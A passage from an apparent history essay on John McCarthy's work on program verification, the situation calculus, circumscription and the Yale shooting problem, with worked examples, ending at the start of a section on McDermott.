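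The source language has only arithmetic expressions. An expression is a constant, a variable or the sum of two expressions. The machine has numbered registers, each holding a number, and a special register, the accumulator, where it does its arithmetic. It has four instructions:

- "li 3" puts the number 3 into the accumulator.
- "load r" copies register r into the accumulator.
- "sto r" copies the accumulator into register r.
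- "add r" adds the contents of register r to the accumulator.

The machine has no jump instructions, so it executes each instruction once, in order, and every program stops. The proof therefore does not have to deal with programs that might run forever.

The compiler takes an expression and a number t. The variables are in registers below t, and the registers from t upwards are free for intermediate results. The compiler translates a constant into one "li" instruction and a variable into one "load". For a sum, it produces code for the first part, then "sto t", then code for the second part with t + 1 as the first free register, and finally "add t".

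To state what correctness means, McCarthy and Painter had to define the meaning of both languages. They defined the value of a sum as the sum of the values of its parts, and each machine instruction by the changes it makes to the registers, as described above. They proved that if each variable's register holds that variable's value before the compiled code runs, then afterwards the accumulator holds the value of the expression and no register below t has changed.

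The proof depends on the second condition. If the code for the first half of a sum could overwrite x, the second half might use the wrong value of x.

The proof is an induction on the structure of the expression. McCarthy and Painter showed that the theorem holds for constants and variables, and that it holds for a sum if it holds for both parts. The first two cases take a single instruction each. For a sum whose parts have the values v₁ and v₂, the argument runs as follows:

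1. The code for the first part leaves v₁ in the accumulator and does not change the variables.
2. "sto t" saves v₁ in register t.
3. The code for the second part uses only the registers from t + 1 upwards for its intermediate results. It therefore leaves v₂ in the accumulator and does not disturb v₁ or the variables.
4. "add t" leaves v₁ + v₂ in the accumulator, which is the value of the sum.

Every expression consists of constants and variables joined by sums, so the theorem holds for all of them, however long.

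The paper's sample expression is (x + 3) + (x + (y + 2)). This is a sum, so the compiler first produces code for x + 3, using register t, and saves the result in t. It then produces code for x + (y + 2) with t + 1 as the first free register. Inside that, y + 2 is another sum, whose first free register is t + 2. The result is 13 instructions. If x is 5 and y is 7, they have the following effect:

| Step | Instruction | Accumulator | Register t | Register t + 1 | Register t + 2 |
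|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | load x | 5 | | | |
| 2 | sto t | 5 | 5 | | |
| 3 | li 3 | 3 | 5 | | |
| 4 | add t | 8 | 5 | | |
| 5 | sto t | 8 | 8 | | |
| 6 | load x | 5 | 8 | | |
| 7 | sto t + 1 | 5 | 8 | 5 | |
| 8 | load y | 7 | 8 | 5 | |
| 9 | sto t + 2 | 7 | 8 | 5 | 7 |
| 10 | li 2 | 2 | 8 | 5 | 7 |
| 11 | add t + 2 | 9 | 8 | 5 | 7 |
| 12 | add t + 1 | 14 | 8 | 5 | 7 |
| 13 | add t | 22 | 8 | 5 | 7 |

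The final 22 is (5 + 3) + (5 + (7 + 2)), as it should be.

McCarthy and Painter acknowledged that this result assumes "+" means the same operation in the source language and on the machine. If a user has ordinary arithmetic in mind and the machine's registers overflow on large numbers, the assumption is false and the theorem doesn't apply. The result also assumes a machine that never runs out of registers.

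Adding multiplication required only seven routine changes, but McCarthy and Painter expected that assignments, conditionals and jumps would require "a complete revision of the formalism". Painter later proved compilers correct for simple programs with such features. By 1970, though, McCarthy conceded that the complicated formalism had "discouraged attempts to apply the method to more complicated languages". CompCert, a compiler for most of the C language, was not proved correct until the 2000s.

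McCarthy and Painter also wrote their proof by hand, although their ultimate aim was to have computers check such proofs. More than half a century later, a programmer with the username xiw used the proof assistant Lean to check a proof of McCarthy and Painter's compiler, in a contribution titled *feat(archive): formalize compiler correctness by McCarthy and Painter*.

### Turing, Floyd and Hoare

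McCarthy was not the first to prove a program correct. The bibliography *Philosophy of Computer Science* lists a paper by Turing, "Checking a Large Routine", from a conference in Cambridge in 1949. In an untitled draft that misdates Turing's work to 1945, McCarthy (1983) acknowledged that Turing had anticipated, for one program, the method Robert Floyd published in 1967. In the Soviet Union, Yanov had found a procedure for deciding whether two flowcharts are equivalent. But his definition of equivalence was so strict that, according to McCarthy's 1970 proposal, nobody had tried to apply it to actual programs.

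Floyd's paper appeared in the same volume as McCarthy and Painter's. He attaches statements about the variables, called assertions, to points in a flowchart, and proves that whenever one assertion holds, the next one on the path holds too. For the factorial program, let N be the starting value of n. A suitable assertion for the top of the loop is s × n! = N!. It holds at the start, when s is 1 and n is N. One pass through the loop replaces s with n × s and n with n − 1, and (n × s) × (n − 1)! equals s × n!, so the assertion still holds. When n reaches 0, the assertion becomes s = N!, which is the desired result.

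The arithmetic is the same as in McCarthy's proof, but Floyd's method lets one reason directly about the loop without first turning it into a function. McCarthy called Floyd's method more intuitive for programs made of commands and judged the two methods equally powerful.

In 1969 the British computer scientist Tony Hoare turned this kind of reasoning into a formal system, with rules of inference for each type of command, which made it suitable for computers. *Research in Mathematical Theory of Computation* (McCarthy, 1973), the final report on the NASA contract, describes a program at Stanford that took Pascal code with assertions attached to its loops and used Hoare's rules to generate the statements that needed proof. A theorem prover then tried to prove them.

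Hoare hoped that people would eventually prove a program, its compiler and the computer's hardware correct. In a passage that *Philosophy of Computer Science* quotes, he wrote that they could then predict the program's results "with a confidence limited only by the reliability of the electronics". Hoare included most of what a proof relies on, but omitted the specification.

McCarthy's own claim to priority was narrower. He wrote in 1970 that his paper was probably the first to describe how a mathematical theory of computation could replace debugging, and that it contained the first formalised use of induction to prove properties of programs. Turing's proof doesn't contradict either claim, because it concerned a single program. But the methods Stanford researchers were applying to Pascal by 1973 came mainly from Floyd and Hoare.

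### Programs that check proofs

Replacing debugging also required a working proof checker. Paul Abrahams wrote an early one at MIT, the subject of his thesis, *Machine verification of mathematical proof* (Abrahams, 1963). His MIT memo *The Proofchecker* explains that the program tried to justify each step of a proof by constructing a series of small formal steps. He ultimately wanted it to check proofs from textbooks, a goal that *History of Interactive Theorem Proving* says he hardly achieved, though it calls the program a pioneering interactive prover in the modern sense. The same history suggests that McCarthy's interest in verifying programs may have helped shift attention from fully automatic provers to ones that work with a person.

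McCarthy also wrote a proof checker. *A Proof-checker for Predicate Calculus* (McCarthy, 1965) describes a Lisp program that Stanford students used for class exercises. The final report to NASA credits him with building the first proof-checking program, but the earliest one it cites is this program, which came two years after Abrahams's thesis.

Around 1971 Robin Milner, a British computer scientist then at Stanford, built LCF, short for "logic for computable functions". It used a logic that Dana Scott had designed for reasoning about programs, including those that may not stop. Milner and Richard Weyhrauch used LCF to work on compiler proofs. Newey's Stanford memo of January 1973, *Axioms and Theorems for Integers, Lists and Finite Sets in LCF*, supplied a large stock of basic theorems for later users to build on. Weyhrauch also began a new proof checker for predicate logic, which became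 known as FOL. McCarthy's work on describing programming languages with axioms in that logic prompted the new design. According to McCarthy's final report, Weyhrauch expected to include the more interesting features of LCF in the new checker.

The Stanford reports therefore document the link from LCF to FOL and show that McCarthy's NASA contract paid for part of Milner's work. They end before the step that made LCF so influential. Milner moved to Edinburgh, where he and his colleagues rebuilt LCF around a new programming language, ML. In this version, theorems have a protected data type, and only a small set of functions, one for each rule of the logic, can create them. For example, one function applies modus ponens to two existing theorems and returns the conclusion as a new theorem.

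Users can write search programs of any size and complexity, but these programs can obtain theorems only by calling the protected functions. A bug in a search program may stop it from finding a proof, but it cannot create a false theorem. Users need to trust only the protected functions, known as the kernel, along with ML and the computer that runs it. This solved a problem with McCarthy's plan to let checkers take bigger steps, which was that a checker that does more at each step is a larger program with more room for bugs.

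Isabelle, a proof assistant that Lawrence Paulson began at Cambridge in the 1980s, descends directly from Edinburgh LCF. Rocq (formerly Coq) and Lean are less directly related to LCF. They store each proof as a formal expression that a small kernel checks, a design that draws more on Automath, which the Dutch mathematician Nicolaas de Bruijn started in the late 1960s. They take mainly one feature from LCF, the use of untrusted programs called tactics to build the proofs. McCarthy set the goal for the early work at Stanford and helped fund it, but the small trusted kernel was not his idea.

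### The case for proofs, and the world outside the computer

McCarthy's reasons for this were partly scientific. He compared his project with mechanics, where one can deduce the planets' orbits from Newton's laws. In the conclusion of his first paper on the theory, he hoped that logic would be as fruitful for computation in the next century as analysis had been for physics in the last.

He also had practical reasons. *Mathematical Theory of Computation and Program Verification*, a draft of March 1975, points out that removing errors after the first version is complete often accounts for the largest part of a program's cost. The 1970 proposal stresses reliability. McCarthy expected users to have much more confidence in a proved program than in one that had only passed some tests, and he hoped that customers would one day refuse to buy software without a proof.

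Although McCarthy was writing to a space agency, he did not mention spacecraft or accidents. He came closest to discussing safety in his remarks on partial specifications, which cover only some of what a program should do. He noted that two of these are particularly easy to state: a program must not get into an endless loop, and it must not use storage that belongs to something else. Partial specifications are useful for safety because one can rule out a particular failure without first describing everything the program is for.

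According to the proposal, there was still no convenient language for writing specifications. Logicians had designed their formal languages for proving theorems about logic, not for everyday use, and programmers would need a system that checked each step of their reasoning as soon as possible. In his 1983 draft, McCarthy returned to his 1965 paper, which had called "the elimination of debugging" the prize to be won. Some of that paper's theoretical problems had been solved, including how to reason about programs that might not stop. But despite an "explosion of effort" on verification, he wrote, the main goals were "still in the future".

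In the 1970 proposal, McCarthy also conceded that verifying a program may involve showing that it interacts correctly with "the world outside the computer", which requires knowledge of the world as well as of the program. This concession matters more for safety than any of the difficulties above. McCarthy thought the requirement did not affect most programs, because their desired properties were purely mathematical. That was reasonable for compilers and numerical routines, but much less so for programs that control machinery.

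By 1975 McCarthy gave the problem more weight. In a draft from that year, he gave the extreme case of a program that operates an anti-missile system. Whether it works depends on its assumptions about radars, missiles and aerodynamics, which nobody can verify by studying the code. According to the draft, David Luckham led the largest effort at Stanford, on proofs about Pascal programs, while McCarthy and Weyhrauch worked on a language for stating what a program assumes about the world.

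## 1963 to 1991: axioms for a changing world, and rules with exceptions

The sentences in McCarthy's airport example left out time, but a program that makes plans has to reason about change. McCarthy proposed a remedy in 1963, and six years later he and Patrick Hayes, a British computer scientist, replaced it with a fuller notation, the situation calculus. In *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy and Hayes (1969) wanted a program that would decide what to do by proving that a course of action achieves its goal. Two difficulties with the notation emerged almost at once. McCarthy eventually dealt with them by adding a form of reasoning that, unlike sound deduction, can lead from true premises to a false conclusion.

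### Situations, fluents and actions

A situation is the complete state of the universe at one instant. Nobody can describe a whole situation, so a program stores only some facts about it. A fluent is a function whose value depends on the situation. For example, raining(x, s) is true if it is raining at place x in situation s. The expression result(p, a, s) stands for the situation that results when person p performs action a in situation s. If it is obvious who is acting, one can write result(a, s).

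The notation also covers situations that never occur. McCarthy and Hayes imagined a Mr. Smith who has an offer of $250 for his car. Nobody could fully describe the situation in which he accepts, but he can work out enough about it to decide not to sell.

Their main example of a plan has two actions. A person, p, wants to talk to another person, q, and plans to look up q's number and then dial it. If S0 is the situation at the start, then S1 = result(p, look up q, S0) and S2 = result(p, dial q's number, S1). Slightly simplified, the premises are:

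- In S0, p has a telephone and a phone book that lists q.
- In S0, q is at home.
- For every situation s, if p has the phone book in s and it lists q, then p knows q's number in the situation that results from looking it up.
- For every situation s, if p has a telephone in s and q is at home in s, then p and q are in conversation in the situation that results from dialling q's number.

The rule for looking up numbers applies in S0, so p knows q's number in S1. The rule for dialling should apply next and put p and q in conversation in S2. But it requires that p has a telephone and q is at home in S1, and the premises establish both facts only for S0. They don't rule out the possibility that looking up the number caused q to leave home.

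McCarthy and Hayes got the proof to work by extending the rule for looking up numbers, so that p still has the telephone afterwards and q is still in the same place. They admitted that these additions were "quite ad hoc".

Longer plans can contain loops and tests, as programs do. One of McCarthy and Hayes's plans for getting home from the office is to walk 17 blocks south, turn right and keep walking until Chestnut Street. They treated the situation as another variable in the program, which the computer changes by acting instead of by storing a number in memory. Using a method that Zohar Manna had just developed for ordinary programs, they derived a sentence of logic whose proof would show that the walk ends and that it ends at home. So one can prove a plan correct much as one would a program. The proof also needs facts about the streets, such as that Chestnut Street is a finite number of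 blocks to the right.

### Having the facts and using them

McCarthy and Hayes divided intelligence into two parts. The epistemological part is a representation of the world from which the solutions to problems follow. The heuristic part is the mechanism that finds those solutions and decides what to do. They thought most artificial intelligence research had dealt with the heuristic part, and devoted their paper to the epistemological part.

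McCarthy and Hayes claimed that an intelligent machine needs an adequate description of the world, and that researchers can study this description separately from the search for solutions. They did not claim that intelligence reduces to axioms. Even a complete set of axioms about the world would not make a machine intelligent, just as knowing the rules of chess does not make someone a good player. The rules fit on a few pages and, together with the position on the board, determine which moves are best, but working out what follows from them is difficult.

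Even this was partly a gamble, as McCarthy and Hayes conceded that people may only think that they use facts, and that something might behave intelligently without being organised in this way at all. They still considered machines that manipulate facts "the best bet". Today's language models show that the second possibility was real, since they do a great deal that McCarthy and Hayes would have called intelligent, and nobody wrote axioms for them.

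The division also let them put off Bar-Hillel's question of how a program would find the few relevant facts among millions. They described a "Missouri program", with the motto "Show me", that does no searching of its own. A person gives it a proof that it should do something, and it checks each step before acting. This would prevent it from acting on a faulty deduction, but it could still act on a false premise.

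In one passage McCarthy and Hayes came close to an argument about safety. They considered producing intelligence by simulated evolution, in which programs mutate in a demanding environment and nobody has to understand the result. They thought this might succeed but "would seem to be a dangerous procedure", because a program whose intelligence its designer did not understand "might get out of control". They did not develop the point, but added that they found it more congenial to try to understand intelligence and expected that approach to succeed sooner.

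### The frame problem

The telephone plan needed only two extra statements about what stays the same, but McCarthy and Hayes calculated that a program with n actions and m fluents could need as many as m × n. They named this difficulty the frame problem.

Describing how each of 100 actions affects each of 100 properties takes up to 10,000 statements. If each action changes two properties, 200 of these statements describe changes. The other 9,800 say that a property stays the same, such as that looking up a number doesn't change the colour of the walls, or that painting the walls doesn't disconnect the telephone. Every new action can require nearly 100 more statements of this second kind.

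This problem doesn't arise inside a program. An assignment such as n := n − 1 changes n and leaves every other variable alone because the language was designed that way. McCarthy and Hayes suggested describing actions similarly, by listing the fluents that an action changes and presuming that the rest stay the same. But the world wasn't designed that way, and they noted that parts of a situation may change independently in some circumstances and depend on each other in others. For example, a lamp can be moved without moving the table it stands on, but moving the table also moves the lamp.

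### The qualification problem

The rule for dialling has another fault. Even if p has a telephone and a phone book and q is at home, McCarthy and Hayes could think of many reasons why the plan might fail:

- The page with q's number may be missing from the book.
- p may be blind.
- Somebody may have inked out the number.
- The telephone company may have printed it wrongly.
- q may have got a telephone only recently.
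- The telephone system may be out of order.
- q may suddenly be incapacitated.

One could add a condition to the rule for each of these, but one can always think of another exception. McCarthy later named this the qualification problem. It is worse than the frame problem in that the list of things that can go wrong has no end, whereas a patient person could finish writing the 9,800 statements about what stays the same.

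McCarthy gave two more examples in his 1980 paper *Circumscription*. In the first, crossing a river in a rowboat requires oars and rowlocks that are present, unbroken and fit each other, and anyone can add further requirements. The second is a well-known puzzle in which three missionaries and three cannibals have to cross a river in a boat that holds two, and the cannibals must never outnumber the missionaries on either bank.

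McCarthy imagined posing the missionaries and cannibals puzzle to someone who proposes walking half a mile upstream and crossing by a bridge, which the puzzle neither mentions nor excludes. Once bridges are forbidden, the man proposes a helicopter, and then a winged horse. When he finally hears the solution, he objects that the boat may leak or that a sea monster may swallow it. None of these suggestions contradicts the statement of the puzzle, so deduction from that statement can't rule them out. McCarthy wanted a kind of reasoning that would rule them out once and for all.

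An obvious alternative is to treat bridges and sea monsters as improbable. McCarthy and Hayes had objected in 1969 that people usually lack the information to put numbers on such things. That objection matters less now that programs estimate probabilities from large amounts of data. In 1980 McCarthy added that people arrive at the normal interpretation of the puzzle before they think of sea monsters, so they have no list of possibilities to assign probabilities to. One could reply that a single probability for "something else goes wrong" would be enough. McCarthy's own solution is close to this but uses no probability. He treated "something that prevents the use of the boat" as a kind of object, and looked for a rule that lets a program assume there are no such objects unless the facts require one.

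### Minsky's objection

Ordinary logic has no rule that permits such an assumption. Adding premises leaves an old proof valid, so it can never remove a conclusion. Logicians call this property monotonicity, and it caused the Advice Taker's trouble with the flooded road.

Everyday reasoning is different, as an example in McCarthy's *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (1983) shows. Someone who knows that McCarthy has a car may decide to ask him for a ride. If they then learn that the car is being repaired, they drop the idea, and if they learn that it will be ready in half an hour, they take it up again. None of these facts contradicts the others.

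Minsky made this objection in a 1974 MIT memo, arguing that an intelligent program must be able to withdraw conclusions and that logic was therefore the wrong tool for common sense. McCarthy agreed that programs had to be able to withdraw conclusions but thought logic could be extended to allow it. He argued for supplementing deduction with other methods "just as formal as deduction". These would supply "rules of conjecture rather than rules of inference". Conclusions reached by conjecture would suit the facts at hand but might turn out false when more facts arrived.

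Researchers call this non-monotonic reasoning. McCarthy had discussed an early version of his own method in a lecture, *Epistemological Problems of Artificial Intelligence* (1977). By 1980 Raymond Reiter, a Canadian computer scientist, had developed a "default logic" for the same purpose, and Drew McDermott and Jon Doyle another system.

### Circumscription

McCarthy's method, circumscription, assumes that a property applies only to the objects to which it has to apply. Let P be the property, and let A(P) be a sentence that contains all the facts about P that one wants to take into account. Circumscribing P means replacing A(P) with this stronger sentence:

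A(P) ∧ ∀P′ [(A(P′) ∧ ∀x (P′(x) → P(x))) → ∀x (P(x) → P′(x))]

The formula means that P fits the facts, and that no property P′ that applies only to things that have P, but not to all of them, also fits the facts. It belongs to second-order logic because "for every P′" ranges over properties, whereas in ordinary predicate logic "for every" can range only over objects.

Suppose the facts are that A, B and C are blocks. Let P′ be the property of being A, B or C. This property fits the facts, and everything that has it is a block. The formula then implies that every block has it, so A, B and C are the only blocks. If somebody adds that D is a block, P′ no longer fits the facts and the conclusion no longer follows.

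Sometimes more than one smallest set of objects fits the facts. If all one knows is that A or B is a block, circumscription yields only that either A is the sole block or B is. In logic, a model is a possible state of affairs in which all the sentences are true. It is minimal if there is no other model in which P applies to fewer of the same objects and everything else is unchanged. This example has two minimal models, and circumscription yields only what is true in both.

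### Which birds can fly

In 1982 Minsky used his presidential address to the American Association for Artificial Intelligence to challenge the advocates of logic. Everybody knows that birds can fly, except for ostriches, dead birds and any other exceptions that come to mind. How would one write that down? McCarthy took up the challenge in *A Bird Can Fly* (1982), a draft from October of that year, and gave a neater answer in a draft of July 1984. The later draft, McCarthy (1984), in *Applications of Circumscription to Formalizing Common Sense Knowledge*, uses a single predicate, ab, for "abnormal". Things can be abnormal in one respect and normal in others, so the axioms distinguish several "aspects" of each object:

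1. ¬ab(aspect1(x)) → ¬flies(x). Things normally don't fly.
2. bird(x) → ab(aspect1(x)). Birds are exceptions to rule 1.
3. bird(x) ∧ ¬ab(aspect2(x)) → flies(x). Birds normally fly.
4. ostrich(x) → ab(aspect2(x)). Ostriches are exceptions to rule 3.
5. ostrich(x) ∧ ¬ab(aspect3(x)) → ¬flies(x). Ostriches normally don't fly.

Circumscribing ab then minimizes abnormality, holding fixed which things are birds and ostriches but letting the set of flying things vary. Axioms 2 and 4 make every bird abnormal in aspect 1 and every ostrich abnormal in aspect 2. No other abnormality is necessary, because all five axioms hold without it if the flying things are exactly the birds that are not ostriches. Under circumscription, therefore, nothing else is abnormal. Axiom 3 then implies that all birds except ostriches fly, axiom 5 that ostriches don't, and axiom 1 that things other than birds don't.

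A person can allow for dead birds just by adding sentences like those for ostriches, without changing the old ones. The same method would help with the flooded road. If the Advice Taker's driving rule applied only where nothing was abnormal, a person could tell the program about the flood without having to find and delete an old sentence. This fulfils much of what McCarthy had claimed in 1958 about correcting a machine by telling it things.

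However, the result depends on which predicates may change. If the program may also change which things are birds, ostriches, penguins and canaries, it can eliminate all abnormality by concluding that there are no birds. McCarthy proposed keeping the choice of what to minimise and what to let change in a separate "policy" database, an idea he called "somewhat unsatisfactory".

McCarthy also checked the bird example with EKL, Jussi Ketonen's proof checker. EKL accepted a complete proof, and he reported that working through it had revealed bugs in his axioms. No problem-solving program used circumscription at the time.

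The same draft applies ab to the frame problem. Two general axioms state that an object keeps its location and colour after any event unless something is abnormal, and further axioms make moving and painting exceptions. McCarthy wrote that his axioms solved the frame problem for a small world of blocks that one can move and paint.

### The Yale shooting problem

Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott of Yale University tested this approach on a simple story. Somebody loads a gun, waits for a while and then shoots a man. In Hanks and McDermott (1986), in *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem*, the story has four axioms, which in the notation used above are:

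1. alive(S0). The man is alive at the start.
2. loaded(result(load, s)). After anyone loads the gun, it is loaded.
3. loaded(s) → ab(alive, shoot, s) ∧ dead(result(shoot, s)). If the gun is loaded, shooting it kills the man, and this is an exception to the rule that he stays alive.
4. For every fact f, event e and situation s, if f is true in s and ¬ab(f, e, s), then f is true in result(e, s). Facts normally persist.

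Let S1 be the situation after loading, S2 the situation after waiting and S3 the situation after shooting. No axiom mentions any effect of waiting, so one expects the gun to stay loaded and the man to die. But circumscribing ab leaves two minimal models:

| | Intended model | Unintended model |
|---|---|---|
| S0, at the start | alive | alive |
| S1, after loading | alive, gun loaded | alive, gun loaded |
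| S2, after waiting | alive, gun loaded | alive, gun not loaded |
| S3, after shooting | dead | alive |
| Exception along the way | shooting ends the man's life | waiting unloads the gun |

At least one exception is unavoidable. If the gun is still loaded in S2, axiom 3 makes the shooting an exception. If it isn't, axiom 4 implies that something abnormal happened during the wait. The intended model has only the first exception, and the unintended model has only the second. Circumscription would discard the unintended model only if another model had some but not all of its exceptions, and no others. The intended model doesn't qualify, because its exception is a different one. The formula doesn't rank a gun unloading itself as a worse exception than a bullet killing someone.

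Hanks and McDermott explained how each model arises. Working forward from S0, one assumes at each step that everything is normal, so the gun stays loaded and the man's death must be an exception. Working backward from S3, one first assumes that the shot was normal and the man survived. The gun must then have been empty, so something abnormal must have happened during the wait.

Only what is true in both models follows, so one can conclude that the man is alive in S2 but not whether he is alive or dead in S3. Hanks and McDermott found the same two outcomes in Reiter's default logic and in McDermott's own system, and again when they replaced the situation calculus with a different notation for time. The result surprised them because researchers knew that conflicting default rules could produce several outcomes, but this example had only one default rule, which conflicted with itself. The paper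 won a prize at the conference where they presented it. McDermott, who had helped create one of the logics that failed, broke with logic-based AI soon afterwards.

### The repairs

Yoav Shoham proposed preferring the models in which exceptions happen as late as possible. This selects the intended model, in which the exception happens at the shot and the man dies, over the unintended one, in which it happens earlier, during the wait. Vladimir Lifschitz obtained the same preference from a more general form of circumscription, which minimises abnormality one case at a time in an order the user specifies.

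Preferring late exceptions is not always right. Hanks and McDermott pointed out that if several years passed before the shot, it would be reasonable to think the gun was no longer loaded. In Henry Kautz's example of reasoning backward, someone parks a car in the morning and finds it gone in the evening, and the preference implies that it vanished at the last possible moment.

Hanks and McDermott's more basic complaint was that circumscription was supposed to provide one simple rule for every subject, but now somebody had to decide separately which conclusions were right and then design a formula to produce them. They considered the preference for late exceptions the real theory, and the circumscription axioms "hopefully harmless decorations".

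In January 1986, after reading an earlier report by Hanks and McDermott, McCarthy responded with *Notes on "Temporal Reasoning and Default Logics"*. He conceded that in some cases circumscription, combined with his current axioms, didn't do what he wanted, and he wasn't sure whether to change circumscription, the axioms or both. But he was surprised that Hanks and McDermott drew such general "pessimistic conclusions" about logic from so little evidence. To show that logic could not handle this reasoning, he wrote, one would have to find a general property of the reasoning that no logic-based system could have.

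In *Temporal Projection and Explanation*, Baker and Ginsberg (1989) based another repair on the idea that whether a situation is abnormal should not depend on how it came about. They joked that there had been so many responses that it was hard to imagine what another could add. The number of successful repairs supports McCarthy's view that the example did not refute logic. It also supports Hanks and McDermott, because each repair needed a principle about time or causes that McCarthy's original formula lacked.

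### What a default conclusion guarantees

With circumscription, true premises no longer guarantee a true conclusion. Suppose a program's memory records that Tweety is a canary but not that somebody has clipped Tweety's wings. The program can wrongly conclude that Tweety can fly, even if every sentence in its memory is true and every step of its reasoning follows the rules.

McCarthy acknowledged in 1980 that whether such a conclusion is correct depends on having taken all the relevant facts into account. In a puzzle, convention guarantees that there is nothing else to consider, so circumscription works like a rule of inference. Someone who met the six travellers on a real riverbank would treat its results as hypotheses. A program could act on these hypotheses at once or, more cautiously, first look for facts that might change the plan.

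The uncertainty in the checked proof about birds lies in one of its premises, the circumscription formula, which amounts to assuming that there are no exceptions beyond those the facts require. EKL verified that the conclusion follows from the premises by ordinary deduction, but a proof checker cannot confirm that this assumption is true.

Some defaults don't carry this risk, because they are conventions rather than predictions. McCarthy gave the example of a customer who orders a birdcage without mentioning that the bird is a penguin. The builder may assume that the bird can fly, and the customer has to pay for the top of the cage. The convention would be fair even if most birds in cages couldn't fly.

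In the shooting story, circumscription leaves open whether the man survives, which is safer than concluding falsely that he does. But a program may need to settle on a conclusion in order to act, and Reiter thought of default reasoning as choosing one consistent set of conclusions and working with it until new information forces a change. Such a program could choose the set in which the gun is empty and conclude, by formally correct reasoning, that pulling the trigger is harmless.

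A program that can withdraw conclusions is also harder to verify. In ordinary logic, if a program's facts imply that a valve is closed, they still imply it no matter what is added later, but with defaults, one new sentence can undo the conclusion.

### Reiter's successor-state axioms

In 1991 Reiter published a way to handle the frame problem with ordinary deduction, building on earlier work by several others. Instead of stating for each action what it leaves unchanged, one states for each property everything that can change it. The axiom for a property F has this form:

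F is true after action a ↔ a makes F true, or F was already true and a does not make it false.

For the shooting story, two such "successor-state axioms" are enough:

- loaded(result(a, s)) ↔ a = load ∨ loaded(s)
- alive(result(a, s)) ↔ alive(s) ∧ ¬(a = shoot ∧ loaded(s))

The axiom for "loaded" implies that the gun is loaded in S1 and still loaded in S2, because nothing in this story unloads it. The axiom for "alive" then implies that the man is not alive in S3. The unintended model contradicts the axiom for "loaded", so it is now ruled out.

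With 100 actions and 100 properties, 100 of these axioms replace up to 10,000 statements about what stays the same. Each axiom is only slightly longer than one of those statements. If each action changes two properties, there are 200 effects to mention, or two per axiom on average. Reiter also needed one axiom for each action to state when it is possible, and the assumption that different names stand for different actions.

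The saving depends on several further assumptions. The most important is that the axioms mention every way an action can change a property. Each action must also have a definite result, and somebody must work out and list any indirect effects, such as the lamp moving with the table. The axioms that state when an action is possible must be complete too, so the qualification problem remains unsolved.

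Reiter showed how to derive the successor-state axioms mechanically from a list of what each action does. If somebody adds an action that unloads guns, the program can compute a new axiom for "loaded" and discard the old one. Some conclusions then no longer follow, because the program has changed its premises, not its rules of inference.

In *From Situation Calculus to Fluent Calculus*, Thielscher (1999) argues that successor-state axioms solve only the representational part of the frame problem. A program still has to infer which properties have stayed the same. To find the values of 100 properties after 50 actions, it may have to carry each property through each action. That takes 5,000 small steps, most of which only confirm that the property hasn't changed.

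Brachman and Levesque (2005) also list in their lecture slides things that the basic notation cannot describe, including how long an action takes, two actions at once, continuous movement and hidden actions by somebody else. McCarthy had called simultaneous events a major unsolved problem in 1983. Later researchers extended the situation calculus to cover many of these cases.

Reiter's axioms restore the guarantee that true premises lead to a true conclusion, but the premises now include the claim that they list everything that can make a difference. For safety, this is the most important change. Suppose someone loads a gun, waits, and then fires it at a man. If a stranger unloads the gun during the wait, the proof that the man dies is still valid, but its conclusion is false because the premises omitted the unloading. Researchers who want proofs about today's AI systems face the same demand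 for completeness when they write what they call a world model.

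## 1971 to 1991: the dispute over rigour within AI

While McCarthy and his colleagues were repairing their axioms, other researchers argued that logic was the wrong foundation for AI. One of the first was Aaron Sloman, a philosopher at the University of Sussex. In his 1971 paper *Interactions Between Philosophy and Artificial Intelligence*, he agreed with McCarthy and Hayes that the two fields had much to offer each other, but he thought their requirements for an intelligent machine were too narrow because people also reason with maps and diagrams. Someone looking at a map can see that every road from a village to the coast crosses the railway, without deducing it from a list of sentences about roads. Sloman complained that logicians tolerated these methods as "heuristics" but did not accept them as valid proofs.

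### Neats and scruffies

By about 1980 the two sides were known as "neats" and "scruffies". Neats wanted to base AI on a clear mathematical theory, usually logic. Scruffies would use any mixture of procedures and specialised knowledge that made a program work. Engelson, Hirst and colleagues (1996) discussed the origin of the words in a newsgroup thread, *who first used "scruffy" and "neat"?* McDermott credited Robert Abelson, a psychologist at Yale. But in 1981 Abelson had credited "an unnamed but easily guessable colleague", and another participant identified the colleague as Roger Schank, who worked on programs for understanding language.

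Sloman recalled in the same thread that in the 1970s the neats were mostly at Stanford and perhaps at SRI, a research institute nearby, while the scruffies were at MIT under Minsky and Seymour Papert. As exceptions, he mentioned David Marr, who tried to make the study of vision neat at MIT, and Schank, who had come to Yale from Stanford. Schank and Wilks (1973) had warned in *The Goals of Linguistic Theory Revisited*, a report from McCarthy's own laboratory, that importing techniques from logic might leave linguistics without the procedures it needed. When Nils Nilsson defended logic in a presidential address to the American Association for Artificial Intelligence in 1983, Pentland and Fischler of SRI replied with *A More Rational View of Logic*, subtitled "Up Against The Wall, Logic Imperialists!" They called his definition of AI as the study of knowledge in logic-like form "far too extreme".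 Histories of the period often sort researchers into two opposed groups, as Poirier (2025) notes in *Neat Versus Scruffy*, but these cases show that the sorting is rough.

The two sides also disagreed about what counted as a result. For a neat, it could be a set of axioms and a proof of what followed from them, even if no program used them, while a scruffy wanted a running program that did something new. Birnbaum (1991), in *Rigor mortis*, tells of a friend who wanted to teach new graduate students about learning, planning and problem-solving. A colleague thought one of the most important things for them to learn was Herbrand's theorem, a result about predicate logic that underlies many theorem provers. According to the *neats vs. scruffies* entry in the Jargon File, a dictionary of programmers' slang, the two sides held each other in contempt. Neats thought scruffy methods "successful only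 by accident", and scruffies thought neats were obsessed with form.

### Knowing what a notation means

In the 1970s several critics of logic designed alternative notations, such as Minsky's "frames", which describe a typical object or event and leave slots for the details. Hayes replied in "In Defence of Logic" (1977) that anyone who proposes a notation should explain what its expressions mean. Logic does this by specifying which states of affairs make a sentence true. Without such an explanation, nobody can tell whether two notations express the same fact or whether a program's inferences are correct. Hayes also thought that critics confused logic with the slow theorem provers of the time, which could be replaced by better programs without giving up logic as a way of stating facts.

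McDermott agreed with Hayes at the time, and in 1978 he applied the same argument to PTRANS, Schank's symbol for moving an object from one place to another. Once someone specifies that a PTRANS expression means the transfer really happened, others can judge whether the inferences a program draws from it are true.

This argument appeals to clarity. It has some relevance to safety, because nobody can check a machine's beliefs without knowing what they mean, but Hayes and McDermott were concerned with the quality of research.

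### McDermott changes his mind

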